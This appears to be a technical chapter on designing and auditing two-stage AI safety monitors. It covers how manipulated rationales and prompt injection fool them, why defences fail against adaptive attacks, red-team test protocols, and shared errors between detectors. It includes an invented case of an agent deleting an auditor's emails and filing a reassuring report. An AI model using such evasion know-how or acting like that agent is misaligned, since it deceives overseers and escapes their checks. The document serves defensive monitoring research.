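Keeping the original input gives the classifier evidence that the writer model hasn't filtered, but this helps only if the classifier weights that evidence heavily enough. In the log-odds example, the builder could limit the rationale's weight to 0.5 and raise the input's to 1. The manipulated conversation would then score 82% instead of 38% and trigger an alarm.

The new weights also lead the classifier to make fewer corrections. Suppose the message from the woman who found a tracking tag in her bag produces the same two values, 2 from the input because of its alarming words and −1 from a rationale that correctly explains her situation. The message scores 38% with the original weights, which raises no alarm, but 82% with the new ones, which raises a false alarm. No classifier can distinguish a successful correction from a successful manipulation using only the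 input and rationale values.

Fixed fields stop user-written text from reaching the encoder if the writer model can answer only with options such as yes, no and unclear. They protect much less against persuasion. Jev's answers have a fixed form, and earlier research found that injected instructions steered it to the attacker's chosen answer only 1.8% of the time. Yet the comments that Wang, Chi and Jiang tested reversed about a third of its correct decisions. That study counted any wrong answer as a success, not just one the attacker chose, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Fixed fields also discard details that the builder didn't anticipate.

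Instructions and markers in the prompt are easy to add but unreliable. In the translation tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence. Marking off the untrusted text, repeating the task after it or warning the judge about it left the success rate at 61 to 64%. A separate language model that checked for attacks reduced the rate to 27%, but it also rejected a third of the harmless answers. At that rate, a monitor that checked 99,800 harmless conversations a day would raise about 33,000 false alarms.

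Leaving out the untrusted text is more effective where it is possible. Wang, Chi and Jiang propose querying the model again without the outsiders' comments and accepting only the decision it reaches that way. This blocked all 75 attacks that had succeeded without the defence, as it must if the model is consistent, because the comments can't influence an answer given without them. However, it also excludes comments that point out a real mistake.

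A monitor has to read a user's messages because they are often the main evidence of harm. With an agent's record, though, the builder could leave out web pages, incoming emails and the agent's own explanations, and have the writer model judge only the user's instructions and the agent's actions. In the invented mailbox case, this second reading would still include the deletion of the auditor's recent messages, but not the agent's reassuring report. It would also omit any legitimate reason for the deletion that appeared only in an email.

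A second rationale writer with a different prompt is useful if the two prompts fail on different cases. Under one kind of attack, Llama-3.1-8B failed to choose the better translation in 7% of comparisons with one prompt and 73% with another. Some prompts are therefore much safer than others, but this result doesn't show that the safer one catches what the other misses. Related models may also share weaknesses whatever their prompts. At the GPT-4o rate for memes, a second rationale would cost another $316 a day for 100,000 conversations.

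Raising an alarm whenever two rationale writers disagree can catch text that manipulates only one of them. But if they disagreed on 5% of harmless conversations, the service would have 4,990 extra alarms a day, five times what a 1% limit allows. A better design gives the classifier both rationales, or a measure of their disagreement, and sets one threshold for the final score, so that disagreement can raise the score without triggering an alarm by itself.

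### Training on manipulated cases

The builder can also add manipulated conversations to the training data, so that the classifier learns how much to rely on rationales when a conversation has been manipulated. The writer model has to write each rationale from the manipulated version of the conversation. If it used the clean version, the classifier would learn that manipulation doesn't affect rationales.

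This training can produce a monitor that detects text resembling an attack without detecting whether it is harmful. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, used only harmless inputs to test models that others had fine-tuned to resist injected instructions, as well as separate filters that flag such instructions.

In one test, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions. An unmodified Llama 3 refused the first question 0.5% of the time and the second 4%. After one kind of defensive training, it refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90%, apparently because the training had led it to associate text late in a prompt with attacks. A monitor with the same bias would be more likely to flag the last part of any long conversation.

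Another test used harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The filter ProtectAIv2 flagged 53.9% of these, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts. For LakeraGuard, the figures were 58.5% and 9.1%. The paper attributes these gaps to the trigger words, but the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways. When the researchers removed the words from the same prompts, the rate fell by about 30 percentage points for ProtectAIv2, to 23.8%, and by about 11 for LakeraGuard, to 47.7%. Most of LakeraGuard's false alarms on these prompts therefore had some other cause.

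A builder can reduce this problem by pairing each kind of manipulated harmful case with harmless cases that look similar. If the training data includes people who falsely claim to be nurses, it should also include real nurses with ordinary questions. Otherwise the classifier may learn to treat any mention of a profession as a sign of deception. The cases in each pair should match in length, position and source as far as possible, for the same reasons as in the checks for label leakage.

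### A test that adapts to the whole pipeline

Replaying known attacks usually makes a defence look better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Two prompt-based defences let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adapted ones.

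Wang, Chi and Jiang compared the two kinds of test on Jev. The table's middle column shows the share of 75 known successful attacks that each defence blocked. The last column shows the relative fall in successful attacks, compared with no defence, when the attack could adapt.

| Defence | Known attacks blocked | Fall in success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to disregard outsiders' comments | 55% | 30% |
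| Markers around the comments | 57% | 30% |
| A marker in place of every space in the comments | 49% | 24% |
| Task repeated after the comments | 41% | 38% |
| Human review of low-confidence answers | 64% | 38% |
| Comments discarded if they seem to reinterpret the question | 65% | 62% |

The last column starts from only about 20 successful attacks, so a single attack changes a figure by about five points. Even so, four of the six defences lost around half of their apparent protection. Human review of low-confidence answers also created a lot of extra work, since it sent reviewers 26% of the correct decisions made without any comments.

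A monitor needs the same kind of test on the complete system, because an attack can fail against the writer model and still succeed against the classifier, or the reverse. The builder can organise it as follows:

1. Fix the whole pipeline before testing, including the prompts, the encoder, any limits on text length, the rules for refusals and the alarm threshold.
2. Decide what the attacker controls and learns. A user controls his own messages, while an outsider may control only a web page that an agent reads. The test should state how many attempts each has and whether either finds out about an alarm.
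3. Start with harmful cases that the monitor catches and harmless cases that it passes. Have people who can't see the monitor's output confirm that each manipulated case keeps its label.
4. Run a fixed set of manipulations, then let attackers adapt to the final alarm decision. Use several kinds of automated attacker as well as skilled people, and leave at least one kind out of all training data.
5. Give attackers the same number of attempts against the classifier on the conversation alone, with its threshold set to the same false positive rate.
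6. Report recall after one, ten and a hundred attempts, together with false alarms on ordinary traffic and on harmless cases that resemble attacks.

The label check in step 3 can change which attack looks more successful. An earlier attack on Jev appeared to reverse 56.6% of its correct decisions, compared with 34.7% for a newer attack by Wang, Chi and Jiang. But the earlier attack often added new facts, which could make a different decision correct. After an independent check for such changes, the earlier attack's success rate was 10.9% and the newer one's was 30.1%.

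The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. If each new version of a message had an independent 10% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who tried ten versions would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The failed versions would probably raise alarms, so the builder should also record whether reviewers would have stopped the attacker before one succeeded. This protection disappears if the attacker can practise on a copy of the writer model, which is easy when its weights are public.

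For each successful attack, the builder can find the point of failure by swapping the rationales of the clean and manipulated conversations. In the log-odds example, the manipulated conversation with the clean rationale scores 98%, and the clean conversation with the manipulated rationale scores 38%, so the manipulated rationale causes the low score. If both swapped versions score high and only the fully manipulated version scores low, the attack depends on changing both the conversation and the rationale.

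If no attack succeeds in 300 independent harmful cases, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%, but only for attackers like those in the test. A new writer model, prompt or encoder changes what the attacker has to fool, so the builder should adapt the attacks again and retest after each such update, even if accuracy on ordinary cases hasn't changed.

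## Measuring whether the two stages fail together

Attackers sometimes fool both stages at once, but two models can also be wrong about the same cases when nobody is trying to deceive them. A builder who treats the stages as independent checks will then overestimate how much harm the monitor catches.

The right measurement depends on how the two models are connected. In a chain, the downstream classifier reads the writer model's rationale, so the writer model's mistakes can pass into the final score. The report on a chain should therefore include how often the classifier corrects the writer model's wrong verdicts and how often it overturns right ones. If the models are separate detectors, each reads the conversation without seeing the other's output, and either can raise an alarm. In that case, the relevant measurement is how often both miss the same harmful case.

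### Where shared errors come from

The worry that components fail together goes back to 1986, when Knight and Leveson tested a proposal for making critical software more reliable in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Under the proposal, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, then ran every version on the same million test cases.

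Students working separately each wrote a version of the same program. Each version was right more than 99% of the time, but at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Several students had misunderstood the same points of geometry.

In a monitor, shared errors can have at least three other sources. One is inherited verdicts, which occur only in a chain, where the second stage reads the first stage's output. A classifier that has learned to copy the first stage's verdicts, for example from leaky training data, also copies the wrong ones.

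Shared pretraining also affects separate detectors, because most language models learn from much the same public text. If that text barely mentions a new kind of fraud, two models from different companies may both mistake the fraud for ordinary business.

Training labels are the easiest source of shared mistakes to overlook. If the writer model labels the classifier's training data, the classifier learns the writer model's mistakes as correct answers, even if it never reads a rationale. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger models on smaller models' labels and found that the larger models improved most on tasks where they made different mistakes from the smaller ones. If the writer model also labels the test data, shared mistakes will count as correct.

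### Corrections and spoiled verdicts

Suppose the writer model's verdict is wrong in a share e of cases. The correction rate c is the share of those wrong verdicts that the downstream classifier puts right. The spoiling rate s is the share of correct verdicts that it overturns. The final decision is wrong if the classifier leaves a wrong verdict in place or spoils a right one, so

$$\text{final error} = e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

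With e = 15%, c = 20% and s = 2%, 1,000 cases divide up as follows.

| Writer model's verdict | Final decision right | Final decision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Right | 833 | 17 | 850 |

The classifier corrects 30 of the writer model's 150 wrong verdicts but changes 17 correct verdicts to wrong ones, a net reduction of only 13 errors. The final error rate is 137 in 1,000, or 13.7%.

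The second stage reduces error only if ec is larger than (1 − e)s, or equivalently, if e is above s/(c + s), which is 9.1% here. If the writer model had a 5% error rate and c and s stayed the same, the classifier would raise the error to 5.9%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same balance point for a model that keeps revising its answer to one question. If the two rates are constant, accuracy settles at c/(c + s), or 90.9% in this example, regardless of where it starts.

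Builders should calculate both rates separately for harmful and harmless cases, at the alarm threshold they intend to use. In the service with 99,800 harmless conversations a day, a writer model that wrongly flags 5% of them produces 4,990 false alarms. If the classifier corrects 20% of these, it removes 998, but if it also spoils 2% of the correct verdicts, it adds 1,896. The service ends up with 5,888 false alarms, even though the classifier's correction rate is ten times its spoiling rate.

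Experiments on self-correction, in which a language model reviews its own answer, measure the same two rates. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models each question twice so that they could revise their first answer. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers and changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers and changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had so few wrong answers to correct.

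On *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, self-correction by five models improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In about 70% of the worsened answers, the model had identified a fault that did not exist.

Yang and colleagues also tried to change the two rates through prompts. A prompt encouraging Llama-3-8B to look for mistakes raised its correction rate from 29% to 49%, but also raised its spoiling rate from 9% to 32%, averaged over three datasets. A prompt encouraging confidence lowered both. Fine-tuning on examples with right and wrong first answers improved both rates. This gives some support to a trained second stage, if its training data includes rationales with wrong verdicts.

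A classifier can selectively correct wrong verdicts only if their rationales look different from those for right verdicts. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) found clear differences in a task very different from monitoring. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, identified teaching techniques in teachers' remarks and wrote a short explanation for each label. A classifier given only the words of the explanation predicted whether the label was right, with an F1 of 83. Explanations of wrong labels were five times more likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could".

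The result may be somewhat inflated because several models explained the same remarks, and the random split probably put explanations of the same remark in both the training and test sets. The models also wrote explanations only when they thought they had found a technique, so the study can't show whether a classifier would recognise one they had missed. Hedges may be rarer in the long reasoning that Chegini and colleagues studied, where models tended to become certain even when they were wrong.

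*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, reports that one step in preparing it had an error rate of 31.4% when the earlier steps had gone well and 47.5% when they hadn't. Errors passed on from earlier steps can't explain the whole difference, because errors clustered in certain papers, which may have been hard at every step. Only 16% of the later step's errors occurred in cases with faulty input.

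### When two detectors miss the same case

For separate detectors, let M₁ be 1 if the first detector misses a harmful case and 0 if it catches it, and define M₂ in the same way for the second. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the miss rates m₁ and m₂. Both detectors miss a case when the product M₁M₂ is 1, and the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by both standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability m and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). So

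$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)}\sqrt{m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If each detector misses 10% of harmful cases independently, both miss 1%, or two of the day's 200. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.25, both miss 1% + 0.25 × 9% = 3.25%, or about 6.5 of the 200. At worst, both miss the same 20.

Correlation needs to be measured separately for false alarms. Some overlap helps here, because two false alarms about the same conversation require only one review. If each detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations, reviewers get about 996 harmless conversations to review a day if the detectors are independent and about 871 if ρ is 0.25.

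The builder can't measure shared misses by comparing the alarms alone. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population from the overlap between two catches, but their formula assumes that the catches are independent, and independence is what she needs to test. Suppose each detector catches 180 of the 200 harmful conversations and ρ is 0.25, so that both catch 166.5 on average. The formula gives 180 × 180 / 166.5, or about 194.6 harmful conversations in total. Together the detectors catch 193.5, so she would conclude that they missed about one, when they actually missed 6.5.

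### Four measures of shared error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the ρ in this formula for factual claims rather than harmful conversations. They gave 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, claims from five datasets and recorded how often two models accepted the same false claim. They judged acceptance both from the models' yes-or-no outputs and from probes on their activations, and adjusted the outputs so that "yes" was as frequent as it was with the probes.

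The average error correlation was 0.25 for outputs and 0.28 for the main type of probe. Two outputs accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for two probes. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The part due to independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Adding a probe as a second detector may therefore make the check more accurate without making it more independent.

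In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. On average, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on HELM, where random wrong answers would match a third of the time, and 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face, where random ones would match 12.7% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the effect of accuracy, because two accurate models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

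Goel and colleagues developed a measure called CAPA, which extends an older one called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share that independent errors would produce. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, CAPA was higher for more capable ones, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers with similar accuracy. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after controlling for accuracy. A builder who checks the writer model's rationales with a closely related model may therefore get lenient grades.

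*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation between models' errors, an average of 0.77. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the estimate.

The outcome itself produces much of this correlation, so comparing it with 0.25 exaggerates the dependence. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters give unrelated random estimates around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Both errors are negative when an event happens and positive when it doesn't, so the correlation between them is 0.92. Spiro's 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the three models share mistakes.

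| Study | What it measures | Result | Value for unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation between accepting false claims | 0.25 for outputs, 0.28 for probes | 0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% and 42.3% | 33% and 12.7% |
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement beyond what accuracy explains | Rises with capability | 0 |
| Spiro | Correlation between signed forecast errors | 0.77 | Can be above 0.9 |

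These numbers aren't interchangeable in the joint-miss formula. With two possible verdicts there is only one wrong answer, so the measure used by Kim and colleagues would be 100% for any two detectors, including independent ones. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency, which equals ρ if both detectors miss the same share of cases. If one misses 10% and the other 30%, a ρ of 0.25 corresponds to an error consistency of 0.20. The coefficients from Gorbett and colleagues have the right form, but the rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair.

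### What a correlated check can still add

A second detector can still help when its failures are correlated with the first's. At a ρ of 0.25, adding it reduces the day's missed cases from 20 to about 6.5.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) make this argument in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment. AI coding agents wrote 48 acceptable versions of the interceptor program. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet majority votes among three versions failed on 131 cases on average, compared with 387 for a single version.

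One version failed 10,469 times and accounted for over half of that average of 387. Without it, a single version would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting therefore protected mostly against an unlucky choice of program, and a builder with test data could have avoided the worst version anyway. The 27 versions that never failed did better than the average vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found less benefit from voting. Nine language models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

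$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When Kohli had the judges reason before answering, the correlation rose to 0.46 and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Two detectors may therefore be less independent if both write rationales.

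A fair comparison for a monitor holds the total number of false positives constant. Suppose one detector misses 10% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. To add a second detector without exceeding 1% in total, the builder limits each to 0.5%, and each then misses 14%. If ρ is 0.25, 5.0% of harmful cases get past both, half as many as get past the single detector. If ρ is 0.6, 9.2% get past both, only slightly below the single detector's 10%.

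In a chain, the correlation between the two stages' errors is a poor measure of how much the second stage helps. In the 1,000-case example, the correlation is 0.81, yet the classifier still lowers the error rate. The correction and spoiling rates are more informative, as is a comparison with the classifier run on the conversation alone. The perfect-chooser score that Hu and colleagues calculated before building ARG can't replace these measures, because a real classifier has to determine which source is wrong.

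### Auditing a monitor for dependence

An audit needs harmful cases that the builder found without the monitor, for example through red-team exercises, user reports or investigations, because random sampling rarely finds shared misses. If both detectors miss the same 6.5 harmful conversations in every 100,000, only about one in 15 random samples of 1,000 passed conversations would include one.

The first step is to cross-tabulate the errors made on the same cases by the writer model's verdict, the full monitor, and a classifier that receives only the conversation. In the 1,000-case example, the full monitor failed to correct 120 of the writer model's errors. If the conversation-only classifier gets 70 of those cases right, the rationale probably misled the monitor on them. All three are then wrong on the other 50, which suggests shared pretraining, bad labels or hard cases.

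The builder should also make a separate table for each kind of harm. Suppose half of the harmful cases are fraud, and each detector misses 19% of the fraud and 1% of the rest. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both detectors miss the same case in 1.8% of all harmful cases, which gives a ρ of 0.09. Adding fraud examples to the training data would then probably help more than using a different model.

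Small test sets give very uncertain correlations. If two detectors each miss 10% of 200 harmful cases and share seven misses, ρ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.7. With 2,000 harmful cases and 65 shared misses, the range is roughly 0.15 to 0.35.

Next, the builder can swap rationales between cases to see how closely the classifier follows them. She takes harmful conversations that the monitor catches and replaces each rationale with a "harmless" one from another conversation on the same subject. She shouldn't retrain the classifier, because she is testing the existing one. If 180 of 200 scores fall below the threshold, the classifier will probably miss most harmful cases that the writer model gets wrong. She should also do the reverse with harmless conversations, to see how many false alarms wrong rationales can cause.

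A swapped rationale may mention people or events that aren't in the conversation, and the classifier might respond to that mismatch instead of the verdict. The builder can check for this by also swapping in rationales with the same verdict. These swaps should change few scores if the classifier is responding to the verdict. Or she can have the writer model argue for the wrong verdict on the same conversation.

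The builder should then replace the writer model with one from another family, generate new training and test rationales, and retrain the classifier. The old and new monitors will miss some of the same cases anyway because they share conversations and labels, so she also needs a control in which the original writer model writes a second set of rationales. If two runs of the original model lead to 16 shared misses and switching families lowers this to 15, the switch has added almost no independence.

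Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Using their main type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, but the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower between families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of probe, that rate was slightly higher between families. The two most similar judges in Kohli's panel were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

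Finally, the builder should keep one detector that never receives the rationale, in training or in use. It could be a probe or a small classifier on the conversation, trained on human labels. It should have its own share of the false-alarm budget and score all traffic, including conversations that the two-stage monitor classifies as harmless. If it runs only on conversations that the writer model has flagged, it can't catch anything the writer model missed.

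Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no labels. The builder gives both detectors a statement and its opposite, such as "the phone's owner agreed to be tracked" and "the phone's owner did not agree to be tracked". If both detectors accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, since one of the statements is false. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this check found 30–78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't find cases in which both detectors consistently choose the wrong statement. The share of pairs on which both detectors contradict themselves is therefore only a minimum for the shared error rate, and it may not be even that if the builder writes pairs in which both statements could be false.
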